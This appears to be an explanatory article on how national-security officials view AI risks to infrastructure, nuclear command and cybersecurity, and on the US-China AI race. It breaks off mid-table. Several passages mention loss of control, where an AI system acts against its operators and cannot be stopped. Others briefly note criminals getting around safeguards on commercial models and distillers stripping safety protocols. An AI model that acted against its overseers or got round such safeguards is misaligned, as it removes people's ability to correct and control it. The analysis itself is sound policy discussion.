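# AI risks to critical infrastructure, nuclear command and cybersecurity as national security officials see them

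## The systems at stake and how officials describe a threat

Since about 2023, governments have treated artificial intelligence as a matter of national security as well as economic policy. They worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, search it for flaws and explain technical subjects to people without training. Officials name four areas where these models might contribute to a catastrophe: the networks and control systems that run power, water and transport; the command of nuclear weapons; the software and encryption that nearly everything else depends on; and public health. They disagree a good deal about which area matters most, and whether the main threat is enemies who use AI, rivals who build it faster, or the AI systems themselves.

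### Infrastructure and the computers that run it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, hospitals, telecoms and banking. The United States counts 16 sectors, each with a lead department or agency, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. Private companies and local authorities own most of this infrastructure, so the federal government mostly advises them rather than giving orders. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) describes a proposal to add the AI industry to the list, on the grounds that an attack on models and data centres could disrupt everything that relies on them.

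Power companies and waterworks use two kinds of computer system. Office IT handles information: email, invoices and customer records. Operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment such as valves, breakers and turbines. A typical controller repeatedly reads a sensor, compares the reading with a set value and opens or closes a valve or breaker, while an operator watches a screen. An email outage disrupts a company's office work, but malfunctioning controllers may cause a plant to flood, overheat or lose power.

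Engineers also maintain office and plant systems differently. An IT department can install a security update and restart the machine overnight, but a plant may have to stop production to do the same. Plant equipment therefore often runs for decades on old software, and some of it acts on any command without checking who sent it. Operators used to compensate by isolating the plant, but many have since linked it to the office network so that staff and suppliers can monitor and repair equipment remotely. An intruder can use the same links, but must also understand that particular plant to cause a particular physical effect. An attack that never leaves the office network can still stop a service if managers no longer trust their systems and shut down as a precaution.

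All of this runs on software, and all software has flaws. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. Encryption protects the traffic between systems and proves who sent a command. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so governments are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. Public health is part of the discussion because hospitals are critical infrastructure and because AI might help someone make a weapon that sickens or injures many people. Officials use the abbreviation CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and hazards.

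### Nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and communication links through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. In the American system, satellites and radars scan for missile launches, and officers in command centres judge whether a signal is real. The president, who alone can order nuclear use, confers with advisers. An order is sent with codes that prove it is genuine, which the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos check before they act. Airborne command posts can take over if an attack destroys the centres on the ground.

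A nuclear command system must deliver real orders even after an attack and never deliver false or unauthorised ones. These requirements conflict, since faster and more automatic links help real orders get through but leave people less time to notice a mistake.

AI could enter this chain well before the launch order, for example by sorting sensor data or summarising intelligence for the president's advisers. Official statements therefore often distinguish a human "in the loop", who must authorise an action before the system can take it, from a human "on the loop", who can stop a system that otherwise acts by itself. The United States, Britain, France and China have all endorsed human control over nuclear use, but such a promise can leave open how much AI may shape what the human decision-maker sees.

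### Who speaks for governments

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the national coordinator for the security of critical infrastructure. Its role in AI policy is currently uncertain. The reporter Eric Geller (2026) noted in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that the agency's October plan mentions AI only briefly. A week later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussion of the president's new task force on AI and cybersecurity. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators.

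The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and helps protect the networks of the military and the intelligence services. US Strategic Command is in charge of the country's long-range nuclear forces and oversees nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, is responsible for testing AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a wider change in federal vocabulary. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government now uses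 "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a choice that some experts call more aspirational than accurate. "SI" in a recent American document therefore means what other countries call AI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's mission as leading unclassified evaluations with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI also examines foreign models for backdoors and is charged with resisting what the government considers unnecessary regulation of American technology abroad. Companies give it access to their models under voluntary agreements. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that it signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

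Britain divides the work in a similar way. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defence and helps them respond to serious attacks. The AI Security Institute, in the science ministry, tests frontier models, sometimes jointly with CAISI. In the European Union, the cybersecurity agency ENISA advises member states, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates online services, including generative AI, and a national emergency response team, CNCERT, coordinates responses to cyber incidents. Intelligence agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States also issue joint statements through their Five Eyes partnership, including one on AI in June 2026.

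Intelligence agencies and testing bodies have different kinds of evidence. An intelligence agency may know what a hostile state is doing but be unable to publish how it knows. A testing body can publish its measurements, but these are taken under test conditions and do not establish how real attackers would use the models.

### The parts of a threat

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what means, through what access, to which target and with what result. Security specialists write one down because a claim like "AI could take out the water supply" is too vague to check or defend against.

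| Part | Question | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who would do it, and why? | A hostile state's military hackers, preparing for a possible war |
| Means | With what tools and skills? | A small team that uses AI to find flaws and write code |
| Access | By what way in? | A maintenance firm's remote connection |
| Target | Against which system? | The OT that runs the pumps of a city's waterworks |
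| Result | With what effect? | Three days without running water for 400,000 people |

Officials call it pre-positioning when hackers keep hidden access to a system for use in a war. If the attacker is a criminal gang, the likely result is a ransom demand. Specialists often describe attackers in more detail. The draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that NIST (2026) released for comment in November sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

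Splitting the threat into steps also makes it easier to see where AI would matter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the team has a 1 in 2 chance of entering the office network, then a 1 in 5 chance of crossing to the plant, then a 1 in 10 chance of causing a lasting outage. The whole attack has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. An AI tool that makes entry certain raises that only to 1 in 50, since the later steps are as hard as before. A tool that doubles the chance at every step raises it to 8 in 100. If AI instead makes each attempt take so little effort that the team can try 100 similar waterworks, with no gain in skill, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63 in 100, provided the attempts are independent. So two people can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about the danger, because they have different steps in mind.

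Uplift is the term for how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the tools and information available without it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines it more loosely as the help a model provides beyond what the user already knows. Under the looser definition, a model that repeats a textbook gives uplift to anyone who hasn't read it, but under the stricter one it gives little, because the textbook was already available.

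Uplift is harder to measure than to define. DualChem, the benchmark that FedScoop describes, tests AI models on 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. The company Scale AI, which built it with CAISI, tested about 30 frontier models and found that they answered correctly about half the time, with the best at roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. These figures are useful, but they describe only the models, and measuring uplift directly requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not. There is no settled official method for this yet. CAISI published a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

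Consequences vary enormously in scale, and two terms describe the most severe. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large loss of life or national breakdown, and existential risk is the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. The hypothetical waterworks attack would be neither. A long nationwide blackout could be catastrophic, but the country would very probably recover. Specialists dispute whether a large nuclear war would be existential. Many people who call AI an existential risk are thinking of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

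### The Homeland Security division of April 2024

The best-known official attempt to sort these dangers for infrastructure dates from 29 April 2024, when DHS published safety and security guidelines for owners and operators. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had called for them. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, gives the three categories at some length:

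- attacks using AI, where someone employs it to enhance, plan or scale up a physical attack or a cyber intrusion
- attacks on AI systems that support critical infrastructure
- failures in the design or use of AI, where poor planning or execution leads to malfunctions or other unintended consequences

The waterworks case is an attack using AI. If the utility itself used AI to predict demand and an intruder corrupted the training data, that would be an attack on an AI system, and the intruder might not need AI. If the same program mispredicted demand during a heatwave and the reservoir ran low as a result, with no attacker involved, that would be a failure of design or use. The main argument for keeping these categories apart is that their remedies have little in common. Better network defence, for example, would not prevent the forecasting error.

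According to Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024), the DHS guidelines focused most on water, power and telecoms. They recommended a four-part routine, taken from NIST's framework for AI risk, in which an operator assigns responsibility for AI, finds out where it is in use, measures the risks, and acts on them. DHS sent the president a separate report on AI and CBRN weapons at the same time, so the guidelines' three categories did not need to cover those weapons.

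An operator can learn from these categories what kinds of trouble to look for, but very little about how much of each to expect. CISA derived them from assessments that the lead agencies for each sector submitted by January 2024, with 90 days to prepare their first versions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed 17 of these assessments and found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that none had fully evaluated the level of risk, meaning the size of the harm together with its probability. Loss of control also fits oddly into the categories, because an AI system that works against its operators would have to count as a failure of design or use, alongside a badly tuned demand forecast.

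The guidelines were never binding. DHS (2024) presented the four-part routine as something that owners and users "can consider". President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the guidelines were based, on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). A later order (text from govinfo) told officials to review everything done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. There seems to be no public notice withdrawing the guidelines themselves, but the work around them has stalled. DHS told GAO that a wider review of infrastructure policy had led to a pause, and as of February 2026 it expected to finish the improved instructions for sector assessments only by 31 March 2027.

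Similar categories have remained in use since the policy ended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report of workshop findings published that November, divides AI incidents into attacks that target AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". This is close to the 2024 scheme, except that it lists unintended actions separately from malfunction.

### Four views of the danger

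Officials and their critics disagree about which of these dangers should drive policy. Some think the main danger is hostile states and criminals using AI, and that defending against them is the urgent task. Others think the greater danger is falling behind a rival, above all China, in a technology that may decide military and economic power. Some officials and researchers fear that AI systems themselves might act against their operators' intentions in ways that nobody can stop. Sceptics reply that the warnings go beyond the evidence, and that old software, weak passwords and human error remain the larger problem.

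## The view that hostile use of AI is the main danger

Cyber and intelligence agencies mostly begin with the people who already attack them. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal gangs were breaking into important networks well before AI models could help them. The agencies argue that AI lets the same people do this faster, more often and with less skill. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. On this view, AI can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its user asks, because the user may be a hostile hacker.

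### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026, six officials signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page appeal from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies to company boards and executives. Stephanie Crowe signed for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, for Britain. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, and David Imbordino, who runs the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, signed for the United States.

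The agencies expect frontier models to exceed what the industry anticipates and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. That sentence is about capability and sets no date for any attack. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported the agencies as warning that models able to wreak havoc were "months away" from public release, which goes further than their text. CyberScoop also put open models, which anyone can download and run, only six to eight months behind the leading companies. If that is right, a company that withholds a dangerous model gives defenders perhaps half a year to prepare.

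The agencies named five weaknesses and asked leaders to act on each:

- needless connections to the internet or to other systems, which organisations should cut or isolate
- slow patching, which they should speed up, especially for operational systems with long update cycles
- old systems that the maker no longer supports, which the agencies call "strategic liabilities"
- loose control over who can log in to critical systems
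- untested plans for a breach, since the agencies assume that breaches will happen

The agencies also asked executives to give their security staff authority and money, and to use AI for defence. "These actions are not new, but are now urgent," they conceded, and CyberScoop remarked that the advice has hardly changed in decades. The advice follows from the agencies' diagnosis, even if its familiarity could make the warning look thin, because if AI exploits the same weaknesses more quickly, the remedies stay the same but there is less time to apply them. In November, Horne likewise attributed the new risk to flaws "tolerated for far too long" and not to new kinds of attack, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

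A more serious weakness is that the signatories gave no evidence for "months" and attached no probability to it. The reasoning appears only in the longer, earlier assessments.

### How the warning developed

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the NCSC thought AI would help attackers mainly with social engineering, which means tricking someone into opening a file or handing over a password. AI could write convincing messages without the spelling mistakes that used to give scams away. The NCSC expected that attackers would still need human experts to find flaws and write attack code, and it assumed no major breakthrough in AI over the following two years.

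By May 2025 the NCSC's main concern had moved from people to software. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* identified AI that helps to find flaws and turn them into working attacks as the most significant development. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40 to 50 per cent on the scale British intelligence analysts use) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences failed to improve. It judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before then, because skilled people would still have to take part.

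The American intelligence agencies give this view limited support. The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) annual threat assessment, published in March, calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century", and Defense One (2026) found that it gives AI far more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions did. Yet its pages on AI are mostly about leadership in the technology, competition with China and human control. They mention cyber operations in half a sentence, and the pages on cyber threats don't mention AI. The director of national intelligence did connect AI to cyber threats in her Senate testimony. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that AI "will likely accelerate these threats" and that both attackers and defenders would use it to work faster, and cited one extortion campaign from August 2025.

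British forecasts became firmer during 2026. In its annual review in November, the NCSC judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) stated the forecast more broadly. A fairly modest attack would fulfil the NCSC's prediction, such as a gang using AI-written code to lock a water company's billing records, even if the water supply was unaffected. In early December the agency went further in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The post makes the 2025 judgement about full automation look dated, since that judgement came before the current generation of models.

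### Which adversaries officials worry about

The two British assessments of 2024 and 2025 sort attackers by skill and name no countries. A ranking by country has to draw on the American assessment and other statements by British officials. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the NCSC's latest judgements on China, Russia and Iran. The table's comment on North Korea comes from an older NCSC statement, made in December 2024, and its comment on criminals comes from a speech by Horne that Al-Monitor (2026) covered in April.

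| Actor | American assessment, March 2026 | British officials, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Most active and persistent threat; pre-positioning for attacks on the US | Most sophisticated and sustained challenge; best placed to use AI against infrastructure |
| Russia | Persistent and advanced threat, in both attack and espionage; also pre-positioning | Most audacious threat |
| Iran | Keen to attack, and effective against poorly defended targets | Linked groups show how to cause indiscriminate disruption at scale |
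| North Korea | Sophisticated and agile; steals at least $1 billion a year and is expanding into ransomware | Mainly seeks revenue and intelligence |
| Criminals | Ransomware groups are moving to faster attacks in greater volume | Most common threat, but behind fewer of the gravest incidents |

Both governments rank China first. The importance of criminals depends largely on whether one counts all incidents or only the most serious. Ransomware is the attack an ordinary organisation is most likely to face, but Horne attributes most of the worst incidents, directly or indirectly, to states. In a June lecture, summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne attributed to states about three quarters of the more than 200 incidents that had affected critical infrastructure and its suppliers over the year to May.

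Almost everything in this table describes what these actors already do, with or without AI. The exception is the NCSC's judgement that China is best placed to use AI against infrastructure and highly likely intends to. The rest of the table could change if AI helps some attackers more than others.

### The exposure window

NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* makes the core of the argument, which is that frontier models find software flaws efficiently and attackers can then exploit those flaws faster and on a larger scale. The full argument has four steps.

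1. AI speeds up the search for flaws, because a model can read far more code than a human expert in the same time.
2. It speeds up the writing of an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into a way in. This applies even to flaws that the software's maker has found and fixed, since the published fix tells attackers roughly where to look.
3. It lets one team run many attacks at once, because software can do much of the work of adapting an attack to each victim.
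4. Patching stays slow, especially where an update means stopping a plant.

The fourth step matters most for infrastructure. Martin reports the NCSC's finding that even state-linked hackers often get in because victims have not installed available patches.

If an operator installs the patch P days after a flaw becomes public and attackers have a working exploit after E days, the system is exposed for P − E days, or not at all if the patch comes first. The table uses invented figures to show the exposure for three operators, once with an exploit that arrives on day 10 and once with an exploit that arrives on day 1.

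| System | Days to patch | Days open, exploit on day 10 | Days open, exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Hospital | 30 | 20 | 29 |
| Waterworks controllers | 180 | 170 | 179 |

The office network used to be patched every time before attackers could exploit the flaw, but now they exploit it first. The waterworks was already exposed for most of the half-year, and its period of exposure grows by only about 5 per cent. So faster exploitation alone does most harm to organisations that patch fairly well, which is not quite what official warnings about ageing plants would suggest.

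The case for worrying about the waterworks depends more on how many flaws attackers can use than on how fast they can write each exploit. Suppose ten flaws in its software become public each year, and attackers used to have time to write an exploit for only one of them, giving 170 days of exposure. If AI lets them write exploits for five, each by day 1, the total rises to 5 × 179 = 895 days, counting each flaw separately. Nearly all of the increase comes from the extra flaws, since five exploits at the old speed would already give 850 days.

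The same calculation applies to zero-days. If attackers find a flaw 20 days before anyone else knows of it, E is −20, and an operator who patches on the day it becomes known has still been exposed for 20 days. The NCSC judged in 2025 that AI would highly likely make skilled attackers better at finding zero-days. It also reported that the gap between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, so the day-10 column describes the recent past better than the present.

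A vulnerability only gives an attacker a way in, and the later steps of the attack may be as hard as before.

### Why weak and strong attackers gain differently

Officials expect AI to help weaker attackers mostly by letting them attack targets that used to be beyond their skill. In the 2024 assessment, the NCSC predicted a "significant uplift", from a low base, in how well novices could deceive people and steal passwords, and a moderate uplift in their tools. According to the 2025 assessment, this would spread through skilled criminals who get around the safeguards on commercial models, use the models to build tools, and sell access to those tools as a service to people who could never have made them.

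Strong states have less need of such help, because they can already get into most of the places they care about. They are limited by their number of trained people. A hypothetical state with 200 skilled hackers can run 20 operations at once if each requires ten people. If AI cut that requirement to two, the state could run 100. The NCSC accordingly expected skilled attackers to use automation to work at scale and avoid detection. It also thought that, in the near term, only the most capable states would have the money, data and expertise to benefit fully from AI in advanced operations.

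Greater reach probably means more ransom demands against hospitals and local councils. Greater scale could let a hostile state secure access to many utilities at once for later attacks, which is the more plausible route to a national emergency.

The NCSC's 2024 assessment, however, expected AI to give novices no help with lateral movement, which means getting from the first computer to others on the same network, and to give skilled attackers very little. An intruder has to do this to reach a plant's controllers. If the judgement still held, AI would lead to many more break-ins but not many more outages. But the assessment covered only the two years to 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

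### Defenders have the same tools

The main objection is that AI also speeds up defence. A software company can run the same models on its own code before release, with full access and no need to hide, and removing a flaw protects every customer at once. There is good evidence that this is happening. Horne said in November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. In a British government trial called Project DROMOS, AI found hundreds of potential security problems in the government's own networks, some of them critical. The NCSC believes that the "structural advantage" will stay with defenders, who own their systems and can change them.

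The agencies reply that finding a flaw does not remove it from machines already in use. A thousand fixes in a month help an organisation that installs them automatically, but a plant that stops for maintenance twice a year falls further behind, and each published fix gives attackers a hint about the flaw it repairs. Some old equipment will never receive a patch because its maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, and so predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep up and a large number that do not.

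This answer is good for waterworks and hospitals but much weaker for modern software that updates itself. Operators of old systems can also disconnect controllers from the internet, the first of the five actions in the Five Eyes statement, but many plants now depend on those connections for remote maintenance. Horne complains that organisations have spent decades "doing tech on the cheap" by keeping outdated systems running.

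If the agencies are right, attacks on slow-moving systems should become noticeably more common. When Horne spoke in November, officials could point to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

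## The view that falling behind a rival is the main danger

Many American politicians and strategists worry more about which country has the best AI than about what attackers will do with it, which is what worries cyber agencies. They argue that a model that finds software flaws protects a country only while its enemies lack a better one, and that much the same is true in weapons design, intelligence work and industry. In their view, a state that fell far enough behind might be unable to defend its power grid, deter a war or negotiate over rules, however careful it had been otherwise.

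The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published the first full official statement of this view in March 2021. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commissioners concluded that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China had the resources, talent and ambition to overtake it within a decade. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

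The Trump administration turned the view into policy. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, described winning the race as "non-negotiable" in the White House announcement. The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The administration treated misuse as a risk to manage while winning the race, and the plan gave CAISI the job of testing frontier models for national security risks.

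In June 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). Democrats make a similar case. At a hearing of the House committee on China that April, André Carson warned of "a future filled with censorship and surveillance" if Chinese models win (*Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*).

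### Why a small lead might matter so much

Two philosophers who oppose racing have set out the argument for it more exactly than most of its supporters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind it:

1. Developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.
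2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all the others.
3. National security therefore depends on which country gets there first.
4. Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which is more plausible if AI speeds up AI research, because then a modest lead can grow. There are early signs of this. The Chinese company MiniMax says that its M2.7 model helped to train itself, a claim the think tank CNAS (2026) noted in arguing for action against Chinese copying. Some forecasters expect a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. At that pace, a six-month lag would equal about five years of progress at the old rate, a serious gap in weapons or cyber defence.

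A lead over a rival might also make it easier to develop AI safely. Bessent said in May that Washington and Beijing would set up some kind of protocol on AI safety, but that this was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a leader can "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down at the most dangerous moment to get safety right. A country that is level with its rival, or behind, has no lead to use this way.

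### How far behind China is

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the gap at three to eight months. In written testimony for the April hearing, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023. In May the Commerce Department put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. In June Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress that the gap had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to four to six, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

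Representative Michael McCaul, a former chairman of that committee, made the strongest claim, saying that China is "no longer months behind us" in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). But McCaul also put China "three to five months behind us" in the same release, so the first remark looks like rhetoric. The best support for a gap of weeks is a company's own claim. In July the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it matched leading Western models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out only in June. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that accusations of copying followed immediately.

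McCaul was speaking about a war game that lawmakers played that month. In the scenario, China begins a huge military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027, and suspected Chinese hackers attack the ports, freight railways and airports that American forces would need. Some attacks cause immediate disruption, while others seem designed to preserve access for later. An AI agent played the attacker, and the lawmakers had to choose which networks to defend first. The war game shows why members of Congress connect the AI race to infrastructure, but not how likely the scenario is or how much worse the attacks would be if China's models were level with America's instead of four months behind.

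### The distillation advisory

American officials attribute part of China's progress to distillation, or training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A developer sends the teacher a very large number of questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. Answers that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable, because the student can learn the method as well as the result. The student's developer pays only for the queries and the training, not for the expensive experiments the teacher's developer ran to find those methods.

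Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the Trump administration defends the practice. But it objects to what the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios calls "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" (quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allegedly hid behind resellers and a grey market of go-betweens to get around American firms' regional restrictions. The agencies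 wrote that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers so that models trained on those answers learn less.

Officials treat this breach of a company's terms of use, which would normally be a commercial dispute, as a security matter partly because distillation lets Chinese developers close the gap without paying for the research, computing power and electricity behind a frontier model. Better Chinese models also strengthen China's military and its capacity for cyberattack, according to the NSA's announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Kratsios had also warned in an April memo that distillers can strip the security protocols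 from the resulting model, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. If so, a distilled model might help with requests that the original would refuse.

There is good evidence of large-scale copying. Anthropic had already reported in February that three of the six companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security recounts. The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development, is harder to accept. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show effort but not how much distillation contributed to the resulting models. Some of the dates are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5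 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain some of the discrepancy.

China's embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. CyberScoop noted that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from artists and authors over their training data.

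The advisory is also somewhat at odds with the fear of being overtaken. If Chinese companies depend on copying American models, they will struggle to pull ahead, and each better American model gives them a better one to copy. Officials could answer that copying saves Chinese developers computing power, which they can use for original research. That is plausible, but it makes protecting models (and deciding which foreigners may use them) at least as important as building them faster.

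### How China and Russia describe the danger

China's government describes the pursuit of dominance as itself a danger. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, it urged the major powers to be prudent with military AI, to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage. More broadly, it criticised an unnamed country, plainly the United States, for pursuing strategic superiority over everyone else.

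The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, also covers civilian risks. It lists unreliable models, leaked data, AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI might escape human control. It also lists disruption to the supply of chips and software, and blames certain countries, again unnamed, for using export restrictions to cause it. Washington regards those restrictions as a defence.

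China's foreign ministry generally says that AI is not only for great powers and should not become a source of rivalry, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美议员焦躁* (2026). This position suits China because it is somewhat behind, just as the argument that a lead is necessary suits the United States because it is ahead. The two governments have agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence, according to the written testimony of Chan, another witness at the April hearing.

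Russia's leaders accept the idea of a race but fear being shut out of it. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and that nobody should have a monopoly. By late 2023 he was warning against dependence on Western models, which he said left out Russian culture. In talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have argued that existing international law is enough to govern them.

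### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Schmidt returned to the subject in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's project as it approached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. These states could start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks against data centres and their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

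If every government expects this, none gains by racing for dominance. The three called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep it stable, they wanted states to say in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and consider inspections. They did not want countries to stop competing, and also recommended making more chips at home and keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

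The nuclear comparison is weaker than the name suggests. A state retaliates with nuclear weapons after an attack, when there is little doubt that one has happened, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, so it must act on an estimate of how far secret work has got. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often very inaccurate. One side could therefore see a threat that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

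They also doubt that cyberattacks would stop a project, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. That could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, they note, and might do so again to avoid a decisive disadvantage. The threat to bomb a data centre would then become more believable as both sides grew more frightened and had less time to back down. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, where war is already possible, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

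Critics see preventive war as one of the main dangers of a race, and the sabotage proposal uses the threat of something close to it to keep the peace. The disagreement is partly about degree, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves allow that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might help, alongside cooperation.

### What a race would add to the risk

Supporters of racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with the payoffs in the second column below, which they then dispute. The third column uses invented figures to add the risk of a catastrophe worth −8 to both countries. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both hold back, 10 per cent if one races and 20 per cent if both do.

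| Outcome | Payoff to one's own country | With the risk included |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only one's own country races | 4 | 2.8 |
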